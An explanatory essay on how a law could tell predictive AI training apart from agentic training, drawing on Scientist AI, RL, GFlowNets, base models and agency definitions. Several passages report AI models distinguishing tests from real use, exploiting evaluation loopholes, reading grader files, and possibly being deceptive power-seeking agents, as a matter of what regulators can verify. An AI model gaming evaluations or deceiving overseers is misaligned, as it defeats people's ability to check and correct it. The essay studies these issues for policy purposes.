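# How a law could separate predictive AI training from agentic AI training

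## What a legal exemption for predictive training would have to define

A predictive exemption is a clause in an AI law that frees the training of predictors from limits the law places on the training of agents. An agent selects actions because of the outcomes it expects from them. A predictor outputs probabilities or explanations and is not trained to choose outputs for their effects on the world. The exemption appeals to researchers who fear AI systems that pursue goals but worry much less about a system that forecasts a storm or explains why a drug failed. It should cover projects like Scientist AI, a design from Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that explains and predicts without goals of its own.

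Before a training run starts, the developer has to know whether the law will treat it as predictive or agentic. The first stage of training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A ruling made afterwards does little to help the company that paid for the chips or people worried about the resulting model. The definition also has to be clear enough to satisfy the courts. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) explains that EU law requires that people can tell precisely what a rule obliges them to do, and that a US statute violates due process if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning.

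### How a language model is made

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token that might follow. Training changes the parameters in many small steps to raise or lower a quantity called the training objective.

In next-token prediction the objective is a measure of error. The training software takes a stretch of existing text, computes the probability the model gives to the token that really came next, and records the negative logarithm of that probability as the loss. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 costs only 0.11. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the whole objective as

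$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right]$$

where θ stands for the parameters, 𝒟 for the training data and x for a text of T tokens. Training pushes this number down. The text is fixed, and nothing the model outputs during training can change it.

Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, is mostly next-token prediction on a broad body of data. It produces a base model, which does little except continue text. When Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

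That further training is called post-training, a term that covers any later change to the parameters, whatever the objective. Lambert divides it into instruction fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. Instruction fine-tuning is still next-token prediction, but on selected examples of questions with good answers. The other two use scores or comparisons. A drafter cannot ignore post-training, because the *International AI Safety Report* attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to it and to extra computation at the time of use.

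Reinforcement learning (RL) works differently from prediction, and Lambert's example of a thermostat that has to learn its job makes the parts visible. The thermostat reads the room temperature and switches a heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action at each temperature. The policy starts out random, and over many trials training makes the actions that led to reward more likely, until the heater comes on when the room is cold. With a language model the prompt takes the place of the temperature, a complete answer counts as the action, and the model itself is the policy. The score may come from a reward model, a second model that imitates human preferences, or from a program that checks the answer. Training then raises the expected reward

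$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x, y)\right]$$

where x is the prompt, π the policy and y an answer that the model has just produced. The training software scores what came out. It has no existing text for the answer to match.

Developers mix these methods. According to Lambert, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by fine-tuning a base model on more than 100,000 worked solutions from an earlier RL-trained model, running large-scale RL, fine-tuning on about 800,000 selected examples, and then running RL again. The two fine-tuning steps use a predictive objective. A law therefore has to specify whether the exemption applies to a step, a run or the finished model. If it exempts "a training run" without defining where a run begins and ends, developers can choose those boundaries themselves.

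### The word "agent"

"Agent" already has several technical meanings, so a statute that uses the word will face disputes over which one it means. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) follows the usual RL vocabulary: the language model in training is the agent, and the reward model is its environment. By that definition, every chatbot trained with RL on human preferences is an agent. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) finds no single clear use of the term and defines an agent as an artificial entity that acts on an objective to change the state of its environment. It notes that a language model on its own cannot act on the world, since a person has to read the output and act on it. By this second definition, the same chatbot is not an agent until somebody connects it to tools. In the law of agency, an agent is a person who agrees to act on another's behalf and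 under that person's control. Legislators have begun to choose among such meanings, as in California's SB 1106, a bill with its own definition of agentic AI.

### Four places to attach the definition

Schuett distinguishes three things an AI law can use to define its scope: how a system is made, what people use it for, and what it can do. For a predictive exemption, it helps to split "how it is made" into the training objective and the training data, which gives four things the exemption can refer to. The clauses below are illustrations and do not come from any bill or treaty.

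| What the definition attaches to | Sample clause (illustration) | When the facts exist |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | "Predictive training is training in which every change to the parameters serves to reduce error in predicting data that existed before the run." | Before the run, in the code |
| Data | "Predictive training uses only data that no AI system produced and that contains no ratings of a model's outputs." | Before the run, in the dataset and its records |
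| Behaviour of the trained model | "A model is a predictor if, in the regulator's tests, it does not favour outputs that would bring about a particular result." | After training |
| System as deployed | "A predictive system returns probabilities or explanations to a human user and has no tools with which to act on anything else." | At deployment, and subject to change |

The right-hand column matters most to a developer who needs an answer in advance. Code and data can be examined before training starts, but the developer can only forecast how the model will behave. A model could also pass the regulator's behavioural tests and then behave differently outside them. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that it has become more common for models to tell test settings from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations.

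A definition based on deployment depends on the system a model runs in, which can change while the model stays the same. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other functions. Developers can also add scaffolding, software that lets a model plan, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps. The same parameters can therefore be used in a harmless question-answering service one week and an agent the next. The fourth clause may be the easiest to check on a given day, but an inspector can't learn from that check what the model will be doing a month later.

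Whether a law should define the training or the deployed system depends on what the law is for. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook for legislators from the policy programme Aspen Digital, starts from the premise that AI has no single correct definition and that each definition is a choice made in a context. If legislators fear that training itself can give a model goals, regardless of who later obtains it, they need a definition that covers training. If they mainly fear software that spends money or sends messages without supervision, it makes more sense to define the deployed system, and the training objective hardly matters. The handbook's closing chapter recommends that some laws not define AI at all and only regulate harmful conduct. That advice suits laws against fraud or discrimination, but not a limit on training, which has to take effect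 before there is any conduct to judge.

### Too much, too little, and what an inspector can prove

A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that the law's purpose gives no reason to regulate, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that the purpose requires it to cover. These errors are easy to confuse when the definition is of an exemption, because an exemption that is too broad makes the law as a whole under-inclusive by leaving some agents unregulated. If the exemption is too narrow, the law is over-inclusive because it still regulates harmless predictors.

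Schuett offers a sample statutory definition of reinforcement learning (RL) as using reward signals to learn a policy that maximises a value function (roughly, total expected reward). A limit on RL in those terms would cover Lambert's thermostat if it learned by trial and error, along with any program that taught itself a board game. Schuett accepts that definitions by technical method are both over- and under-inclusive, though he also rates them as precise, understandable and easy to apply. His remedy is to combine elements, such as in a rule for facial recognition systems that are used in law enforcement and built with one named kind of training. A limit on RL could likewise apply only above a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP, the usual measure of how much computation a training run used), which would exclude the thermostat.

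The EU had the same difficulty with its first draft of the AI Act in 2021, which defined AI as software built with any technique on a list in an annex. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021), by AI lecturers at Deggendorf Institute of Technology, objected that this classed almost all software as AI. Schuett, in the revised version of his article, called the term an "empty shell" and said the substance lay in two annexes that worked together, the list of techniques and a list of high-risk uses. Both readings hold up, because the definition was very wide and other terms in the law narrowed its effect. Cavello and colleagues find this to be common in AI legislation. The definition in a predictive exemption gets less help from other terms if the law's limits apply to training itself, before anyone has decided on a use.

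A precise definition is also of little use if nobody can establish whether a developer meets it. A developer's files record which loss function the code computes, where the data came from, and whether the software scored the model's outputs and fed the scores back. They don't record whether an output was "chosen for its effects on the world", although that is a reasonable description of what worries people about agents. *Avalon-M1* (2026) shows how detailed the records of an RL run can be. For each session, its developers kept every tool result with its text and reward, every error, and the reason the session ended. Every one to three days, they checked between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions across 147 training environments for behavior such as attempts to read the grader's files. These developers were auditing themselves with full access, though, and an outside inspector would also need some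 assurance that the logs were complete.

A regulator could not distinguish predictive from agentic training using hardware evidence alone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that training repeatedly rewrites a model's weights, so a monitor might recognise it from changes in memory, and rates this method as feasible within three years. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) reports a classifier that separates training from inference (running a finished model) and from work unrelated to machine learning. The classifier was highly accurate on data that included 59 training jobs disguised as something else. With such a tool, a regulator could learn that a company was training a model, but would still have to inspect the code to find the training objective.

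### A closed list or a general standard

An exemption can list the permitted methods or state a general test. A list might allow only next-token prediction on text that existed before the training run, and leave every other method subject to the limits. A general test might exempt "training that does not cause a model to pursue goals". *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-off. Legislators decide what a specific rule requires when they draft it, which gives developers certainty and makes enforcement cheaper, but the rule can go out of date and encourage box-ticking. With a general principle, the regulated companies work out what it requires when they act, and the regulator judges the result. A principle stays relevant for longer but costs more to enforce.

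For the most advanced AI systems, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles under close supervision and adding rules over time, partly because they assume developers are best placed to devise good safety practices. That assumption is plausible for safety testing but much less so for an exemption, because a company interpreting the standard would be deciding whether the law applies to it at all. A list of training methods looks safer here, at least if somebody has the power to amend it. In the United States, Congress would have to draft that power carefully. Cavello and colleagues warn that since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, Congress can no longer count on agencies to settle what a vague term means. This is slightly overstated, because Congress can still expressly assign a specific question to an agency, and updating a list of training methods would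 be a good candidate.

Two further provisions can strengthen either form. A burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is unclear. Missing logs count against the developer if it must show that a run qualifies, whereas a developer gains by keeping poor records if the regulator must show that the run does not. An anti-avoidance rule lets a regulator judge an arrangement by its substance, even if each part complies with the law. Suppose a company trains a model under the exemption and passes it the next day to an affiliate, which adds RL in a run too small to trigger the limits. Each step is lawful by itself, but the rule would allow the regulator to treat them as one. The rule also removes some of the certainty that the closed list was meant to provide, because even an honest developer can't be sure which steps a regulator will later treat as a single plan.

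Four kinds of training in use today put these definitions to the test:

- **Pretraining on text alone:** next-token prediction that yields a base model, which some researchers think learns to simulate the agents who wrote the text.
- **Preference fine-tuning:** post-training on judgements of which of two outputs is better, either by RL (RLHF) or by a direct loss such as DPO.
- **Reasoning RL:** RL on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code.
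- **Training on self-generated data:** training on text that the model itself, or another model, produced.

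## Scientist AI, the system an exemption is meant to permit

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed an AI system that would explain the world without acting in it. This system, called Scientist AI, has two parts. A world model generates causal theories to explain a body of observations, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If a chemist asked whether a compound damages the liver, the system might return 0.11, along with the arguments behind that number. Bengio and colleagues foresee three uses: speeding up human science, checking actions that AI agents propose, and helping researchers build more capable AI with less danger.

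Their paper urges policymakers to invest in safer paths, and it calls for legislation and treaties because a user could misuse the system or turn it into an agent. It does not present the design as a case for a legal exemption. LawZero, the nonprofit that now develops the design with Bengio as scientific director, promotes it as a safer way to build AI. Neither Bengio nor LawZero seems to have publicly and explicitly asked for an exemption. Scientist AI is still a good first case for a drafter to consider, because an exemption that excluded it would lose much of its purpose.

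### What the design removes

Bengio and colleagues break agency into three properties, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another when nothing else distinguishes them, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. They argue that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers they fear. Scientist AI has intelligence but no goal-directedness. It also has very few affordances, because it can only report probabilities, and each question has only one correct probability.

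A statute could borrow "goal-directed" from this account, but a small change in training can be enough to meet the definition. In the paper's examples, a classifier trained on log likelihood, the same loss used for next-token prediction, is not goal-directed, but one that artificially gives one class twice the weight of another has a preference. A hospital might want that weighting in a program that screens for tumours, because a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm. Read literally, the definition would classify the screening program as agentic.

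### From observations to a probability

The long-term plan from 2025 begins by weighing theories. Bayes' rule gives each theory T a probability in light of the data D:

$$P(T \mid D) \propto P(T)\,P(D \mid T)$$

The first factor, the prior, favours short theories and falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write a theory down. The second, the likelihood, measures how well the theory accounts for the data. Suppose two theories of how a drug works fit the data equally well, but one takes 10 bits to state and the other takes 12. If each extra bit halves the prior, the shorter theory is four times as probable. If there are no other candidates, the shorter theory has a probability of 80% and the longer one 20%. These probabilities are the Bayesian posterior over theories.

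No computer could list every theory about the world, so the next step is training a neural network to generate theories with roughly the right frequencies. Bengio and colleagues propose building on generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which learn to produce objects with probability proportional to a score called the reward. Here the objects are theories, and the reward is the prior times the likelihood. In the drug example, a well-trained GFlowNet would produce the shorter theory in four out of five samples.

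The inference machine, a second neural network, then learns to average over the theories:

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_T P(y \mid x, T)\,P(T \mid D)$$

where x is the question and y a possible answer. If the shorter theory gives a 1% chance of liver damage and the longer one gives 50%, the average is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 11%. A system that had settled on the likelier theory would have reported 1%. This is the main safety argument for the Bayesian approach: a plausible theory that predicts harm still counts, even when it isn't the favourite.

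Much of the inference machine's training data would come from simulations that the world model runs, so two of the sample clauses in the previous section would exclude Scientist AI. One limited predictive training to data that existed before the run, and the other excluded anything an AI system produced. A drafter could add "or simulations computed from such data", but would then have to specify which machine-made data counts as a simulation. The short-term plan is even harder to fit within the exemption, because it involves fine-tuning an existing frontier model to serve as a safety check on other systems, and developers have usually already trained such models with RL.

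Scientist AI is still far from a working product. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tried these inference methods only on narrow subjects, with theories short enough that networks much smaller than a frontier model could generate them.

### Whether a ban on reinforcement learning would catch it

GFlowNet training closely resembles RL because both use scores on a network's own outputs to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Bengio and colleagues call a GFlowNet a "stochastic policy" and discuss its difficulties in the RL terms exploration (finding good theories) and exploitation (getting their details right). A law that defined RL as learning from scores on a model's own outputs would cover GFlowNet training.

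The difference lies in what training does with the scores. Ordinary RL maximises reward, so it could settle on the 10-bit theory and produce nothing else. A GFlowNet matches reward and preserves the 80–20 split. Schuett's sample definition of RL requires a policy that maximises a value function, and LawZero's lawyers could argue that matching is not maximising. The argument would be shaky, because simple algebra turns one into the other. Take an RL system that receives the logarithm of the score R as its reward, plus a bonus H for keeping its outputs varied, known as an entropy bonus. It maximises

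$$\mathbb{E}_{T \sim \pi}\left[\log R(T)\right] + H(\pi)$$

and the policy π that does this best picks each theory with probability proportional to R(T). That is exactly the GFlowNet's target. A developer could reach the same trained model by a method that everybody calls RL, and a court would be ruling on how the engineers had chosen to write their equations.

Exempting GFlowNets by name would permit too much, because the method works with any positive score. A company could train one to write sales messages with probability proportional to the money each message brought in. Bengio and colleagues also note that changing a setting called the "temperature", which controls the power to which scores are raised, can turn a GFlowNet into an approximate optimiser. Raising the scores to the tenth power, for example, changes the odds between the two drug theories from 4 to 1 to more than a million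 to 1.

The theory generator's theories are scored using a prior and a fixed dataset, so a theory's score would be the same if nobody ever read it. The sales writer's score can be computed only after customers have read its messages and spent money. This difference is a much better basis for a law than the name of the algorithm.

### The 2026 design and its safety proof

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a 2026 paper from LawZero by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, made that distinction a formal requirement. It focuses on one component, the Predictor, which assigns probabilities to statements that are either true or false.

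Scientist AI's training data first goes through "contextualization", which records measurements and proven theorems as facts and nearly everything else as statements that somebody made. For example, the claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward is recorded as something "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025", and its truth becomes a separate, unobserved variable. One component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might explain the recorded data, and another, the Predictor, estimates how probable they are. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes the pair as a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator.

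Contextualization is meant to stop the Predictor from imitating people. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that contextualization gives the Predictor no incentive to reproduce the goal-directed or deceptive patterns in human writing. For the same reason, the full design does not start from a pretrained language model. The paper sets out requirements for contextualization but does not yet provide a finished algorithm.

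The training objective is a number that reaches zero only when the Predictor's answers equal the Bayesian posterior. Bengio and colleagues also bar any signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a Predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers, whether those consequences have happened, are predicted or are merely desired. The ban covers the objective, the rule for updating parameters and the rule for choosing among saved versions of the model. This requirement, which matters most for a statute, rules out RL that gives a system preferences about future states of the world but still allows some uses of a score.

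Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose use would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set threshold even behind a safety filter:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss, before training has favoured any of them. C is the most that training can multiply this share. With invented numbers, if one Predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes such Predictors at most a thousand times as common, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers, and that C is small because training never receives a signal that points towards harm. Both arguments are plausible, but the theorem assumes a limit on C, so a regulator shouldn't treat it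 as a certificate for a particular model.

Bengio and colleagues also exclude several matters a legislator would care about: deliberate misuse, honest errors from too little data or computation, and the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor.

### A legal test based on consequences

The requirement can be written fairly directly as a clause: "Training is predictive if no output is reinforced because of its effects on the world." Reinforcement has to include choosing between versions of a model as well as changing its parameters. Otherwise a developer could train twenty Predictors on fixed data, release them all, and keep the one whose answers had the most profitable effects.

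An inspector could apply the clause by tracing every input to the training objective and the selection rule. In Scientist AI, each input should come from the prior, the fixed dataset or a computation on them. Bengio and colleagues suggest a structure that would make this easier to see. One part of the objective trains the Predictor's explanations of past data. Another trains its forecasts and uses a "stop-gradient", an instruction in the code that lets the forecasts draw on the explanations but prevents forecast errors from changing them.

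The requirement also has a mathematical version, called consequence-invariance, which is less useful in court. Roughly, if two futures are equally probable given the past and the prior, swapping their labels must make no difference to training. The paper's example is a marker that moves left or right along a number line, where the published forecast shifts the odds of each step. A consequence-invariant Predictor cannot steer the marker to +5 from both sides, because it must treat +5 and its mirror image, −5, alike. It can steer the marker to zero, which has no mirror image. The paper acknowledges this gap and says the property is difficult to test or certify from a system's outputs. A statute would do better to borrow the plainer requirement about signals in the code.

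The word "because" in the clause should refer to what the training software computes, not to the developer's motives. The hospital that doubles the weight on missed tumours does so because of what happens to patients, so a hostile reader could say that its training signal is based on desired consequences. But the software computes the loss from old scans and known diagnoses, and nothing that happens after the program gives an answer affects that loss.

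More seriously, the clause permits a Predictor that a user can turn into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next to reach some goal and having other software carry out the answers. Bengio and colleagues describe this conversion themselves. A law aimed at such systems therefore needs a second rule for deployment. The sample clause that allowed answers only to a human user would be too strict, because it would forbid using the Predictor to restrain an agent. *AI Safety* (2026) describes such a use, in which the Predictor acts as a supervisor inside a larger system and estimates the risk when, for instance, an agent proposes to deploy a software patch.

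### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The consequence test is most useful where a forecast affects its own accuracy. Suppose a widely trusted system publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If the figure is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 10% chance of failing. If it is 50% or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99%. Two forecasts are then correct once published:

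| Forecast published | Chance that the bank fails | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.06 |

Suppose the developer trains the system on the outcomes of its own published forecasts, with ordinary prediction error as the objective. Training favours the 99% forecast, because a bank that is almost certain to fail is easier to predict than one that will probably survive. This happens even though nobody asked the system to make the bank fail. An exemption for "training that reduces prediction error" would cover this run. The consequence test excludes it, because the forecast's effect on depositors affects the training signal.

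Scientist AI avoids that feedback by treating publication as an intervention, meaning an outside change to the situation the Predictor reasons about. The Predictor can estimate a 10% chance that the bank fails if the system publishes 10%, and a 99% chance if it publishes 99%. What then happens to the bank does not affect the current training run. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of which figure to release to separate software that follows explicit, audited criteria, such as preferring the forecast with the lower estimated risk of harm. Scientist AI therefore does choose an output for its effects on the world, but only at deployment and by a rule that people can read. A clause that forbade *choosing* outputs for their effects, instead of *reinforcing* them, would exclude Scientist AI, which the exemption is meant to permit.

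Publishing a forecast can make it wrong. If drivers stay home when a traffic jam is predicted, the chance of a jam might be 20% after a forecast of 50% or more, and 80% after a lower one. No published figure would then be right. The 2026 design would publish the figure that comes closest, about 50%, which is still off by 30 percentage points. The 2025 paper suggests having the system forecast what would happen if it didn't exist or had no influence. It would then answer 80%, but that is the chance of a jam only if drivers haven't heard the forecast.

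Retraining is harder to deal with. Bengio and colleagues allow later runs to include the results of earlier forecasts as ordinary observations, but they forbid choosing between versions of a model based on their error after deployment. If read too broadly, that ban would stop a weather service from following good practice and replacing a model whose rain forecasts keep failing. Forecasts do not affect rain, so publishing them does not affect their error. The clause could exempt selection based on outcomes that the model's output cannot influence, and require the developer to prove that lack of influence. A developer could easily prove it for rain, but would find it nearly impossible for bank failures, elections or share prices.

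### Formal definitions of agency

A legislature could instead define "agent" directly, drawing on a small technical literature. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. A thermostat that learns by trial and error is an agent under this definition, because if the heater were rewired to cool the room and training were run again, the thermostat would learn the opposite rule. By contrast, training Scientist AI would produce the same Predictor even if its answers had different effects, as long as the dataset stayed the same. This definition agrees with the consequence test. A regulator could apply it by having a developer train small copies of a system in two simulated worlds where its outputs have different effects, then compare the copies. The result would be evidence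 about the training method, but not proof about the full-sized model.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure of how far a system's behavior is directed at a given goal. It compares how well two assumptions predict the system's choices: that it pursues the goal, more or less reliably, and that it chooses at random. Suppose a system can press either of two buttons, and only one gives a reward. If it always presses that one, assuming that it pursues the reward predicts every choice, and it scores log 2, about 0.69. If it presses at random, it scores zero. Lawmakers could set a threshold, but they would also have to specify which goals count. An excellent forecaster behaves as if it were pursuing accuracy, so it would score high on that goal, and a law that counted accuracy would class the best predictors as the most agentic.

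*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that no measurement of agency is absolute, because whether a system counts as an agent depends on choices the observer has already made, such as where to draw the system's boundary and what counts as a goal. In Scientist AI, there is no agent if the boundary is drawn around the Predictor alone, but if it also includes the software that picks the bank forecast, the whole behaves as if its goal were the bank's survival. Bengio and colleagues accept that the overall system may be agentic even if the Predictor is not.

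The objection is less damaging to a statute than to a science of agency, because legislators can stipulate the boundary. But "the model is not an agent" is useless as a legal standard until the statute defines what belongs to the model. The consequence test has a smaller version of the same problem, because a drafter has to decide what counts as part of "the world". A customer's purchase is plainly an effect on the world. It is much less clear whether a rating from a paid evaluator inside the company is one, or the result when a program runs code the model wrote on a sealed computer.

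## A base model trained only to predict text

Ordinary pretraining raises none of those boundary questions, because the software only compares the model's probabilities with existing text. The simplest exemption would read: "Training is predictive if its only objective is next-token prediction." An inspector could check this by reading the code that computes the loss, and nearly every base model would qualify. But much of the training text comes from people who were pursuing goals, and a model that predicts it well has to learn how such people behave.

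### Why predicting text means modelling its authors

Engineers call the loss in next-token prediction cross-entropy. If p is the distribution that the training text comes from and q is the model's own distribution, the average loss has two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\log q(x)\right] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The entropy H(p) measures how unpredictable the text is, and training cannot reduce it. The divergence D measures how far the model's probabilities q are from the real ones p, and it reaches zero only when they match. Training can therefore lower the loss only by bringing q closer to p, and p includes how often people plan, lie and make mistakes.

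Suppose half the reviews of a product end with "recommended" and half with "avoid". A model that ignores the rest of the review gives each ending 50% and has an average loss of 0.69 on that word. It could cut this loss by more than half, to 0.33, by using the earlier sentences to infer what the reviewer meant to convey, if it gave the ending it expected 90% and was right nine times in ten.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. A single unit in the network predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative. When the researchers forced that unit to an extreme value, the network wrote glowing or hostile reviews, depending on the value.

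Andreas also built a cleaner example, an artificial encyclopaedia with three equally common kinds of author. The first kind believes one set of claims, the second believes another, and the third believes everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on 10,000 of their articles, without author labels. Roughly a third of the articles it generated fitted each kind of author. A simple classifier could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state partway through an article. When Andreas started the network in a state typical of the first kind of author, it wrote claims consistent with that author's beliefs 89% of the time.

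This was a toy network trained on toy data, and Andreas claims only that real language models sometimes infer beliefs and goals, and do so approximately. But reducing the loss favors such inferences in both cases, and does so more specifically as the easy gains from grammar and vocabulary run out.

### The simulator argument

Andreas's network as a whole held no consistent view, since one article could contradict the next, but once it had started an article it could write like a consistent author. Writers on AI safety forums made a similar argument in 2022. They called the model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra, terms that researchers still use. On this view, a language model produces both a swindler and his victim without sharing the aims of either, much as the laws of physics govern a person without sharing that person's aims. Pretraining also gives the model no reason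 to prefer one effect on the world to another, because the model never observes any effects.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes the simulator as a combination of the base model, the software that repeatedly samples a token and adds it to the text, and an interface such as a chat window. This simulator has "no agency of its own, not even in a degraded sense", although a simulacrum can play the part of a full agent.

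In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) ask how people could use such a predictor safely. They treat a prompt as a condition, so the model predicts what would probably follow if that text had appeared in its training data. A user could supply the opening of a research project and ask for the results a year later, and the model would have to predict what the researcher did in between. Their main worry is that the most likely author of an impressive result may be another AI system, possibly a malicious one. An accurate predictor would then produce what the malicious system would have written, and the user might not notice.

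Hubinger and colleagues are also less certain that the model has no aims. The possibilities they list for a pretrained network include a loose collection of heuristics, a simulator of people, an agent that minimises its own loss and a deceptive agent seeking power. They expect a plain predictor to be easier to obtain than a system with most other goals, because prediction is a simple objective. However, a regulator who has checked only the loss function knows only that the model learned from a prediction task, and Hubinger and colleagues warn that nobody can safely do anything with a model on that knowledge alone, because its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs could be arbitrary.

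Another problem is that prediction from fixed data is cut off from its consequences only within a single training run, not across a series of them. *why simulator ais want to be active inference ais* gives the example of a model that finds a good way to explain a formula. Users learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs, and the next model trains on those pages. Training then reinforces the computation that produced the explanation, through its effect on the world, even though every run used only next-token prediction. The essay doesn't claim that this makes the model want anything.

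### How a prompt brings up an agent

A short calculation shows how little it takes to get goal-directed text out of a predictor. Suppose 5% of the authors in the training data are recording their work towards a goal, such as repairing a program, and the rest are only describing or discussing things. A prompt contains a fault report and a first typed command, and it is 40 times likelier to come from somebody in the 5%. By Bayes' rule, the weight on a goal-directed author becomes

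$$\frac{0.05 \times 40}{0.05 \times 40 + 0.95 \times 1} \approx 0.68$$

If goal-directed authors run a test next 60% of the time and other authors 1% of the time, the predicted probability of a test rises from about 4% without the prompt to 41% with it. A second piece of equally strong evidence would raise the probability that the author is goal-directed to almost 99%. These changes don't require any change to the model's parameters. A real network's outputs can follow the same pattern without the network doing this calculation explicitly.

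A base model trained only to predict text can produce an agent's behaviour without being an agent. It would write the burglar's part in one prompt and the detective's in the next, whereas an agent would bring its own preferences to every conversation.

Depending on its purpose, a law might need to address only whether the model is an agent or only whether it behaves like one. The first matters for a law meant to stop training from creating unwanted goals, because a user can't remove such goals by writing a different prompt. Behaviour is enough for a law against harmful autonomous software, since a company that loses its backups suffers the same harm whether the goal belonged to the model or to a character it was simulating.

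### Imitating recorded actions

The tokens in the cross-entropy formula can stand for mouse clicks, steering angles or purchase orders as well as words. If each token records what somebody did in a situation, a model that predicts the next one has learned a policy, meaning the probability of each action in each situation.

Suppose workers in a cold building flip a coin to decide whether to switch the heater on. Each line of a log records first whether the room was comfortable an hour later, then what the worker had done. The room becomes comfortable 90% of the time with the heater on and 10% of the time with it off. A model that predicts this log well will give "on" a probability of 50% overall, but 90% when the line begins with "comfortable". Starting each line with "comfortable" and connecting the model's prediction to the heater switch would make a working thermostat, even though the workers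 weren't aiming for comfort and the training never maximised a reward.

Decision Transformer, a 2021 system, uses this method on records of video games and simulated robots. The operator enters a high score, and the model predicts the actions that go with it. In 2022 DeepMind trained Gato, a single network, on text, images and recorded actions from hundreds of tasks. Gato could hold a conversation, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. Much of its action data came from agents trained by RL, but Gato itself was trained to predict.

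Developers of language models now do something similar during pretraining. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested saved copies of their own base model from five successive stages. The first two stages used general text, and the second also included questions, answers and instructions. The third stage added trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an agent's reasoning, its commands and their results. The model's success rate at repairing real software faults rose from 10.15% at the end of the second stage to 27.30% at the end of the third. In that third stage, the developers also quadrupled the length of text the model trained on, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the trajectories.

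The consequence test from the Scientist AI proposal doesn't solve this problem. In the heater example, none of the model's outputs affected the log, so the run would pass. Bengio and colleagues instead rely on contextualization to prevent imitation.

### Experiments on base models

Until recently, researchers mostly used fixed questions to estimate the agentic ability of base models indirectly. Qin and colleagues ran six openly available base models as agents, without changing their parameters. Scaffolding gives the model a document that looks like a work log. The model writes its reasoning and a command, the scaffolding runs the command and adds the result to the document, and the model continues for up to 30 steps. Each log opens with three steps written by a post-trained model. The researchers checked that these steps didn't give away the solution. If the base model gives up before editing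 anything, or repeats itself, it gets one hint.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs from public software projects, the models fixed between 4% and 39% on a single attempt, depending on the model and the scaffolding. The borrowed opening helped, but the models could fix some bugs without it. On a sample of 100 bugs, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base fixed 24% without the opening and 33% with it, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base fixed 28% without it and 42% with it. The bugs are public, so the pretraining text may have contained some of the fixes. The models also succeeded on 12.5% to 26.7% of command-line tasks and 14.6% to 29.4% of research questions that required searching for answers.

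The format of the log mattered even more than the opening. When the researchers required the whole log to be in JSON, a rigid data format, Qwen's success rate fell from 33% to 4.33%. A regulator who tested the model in that format could easily have concluded that it was barely an agent.

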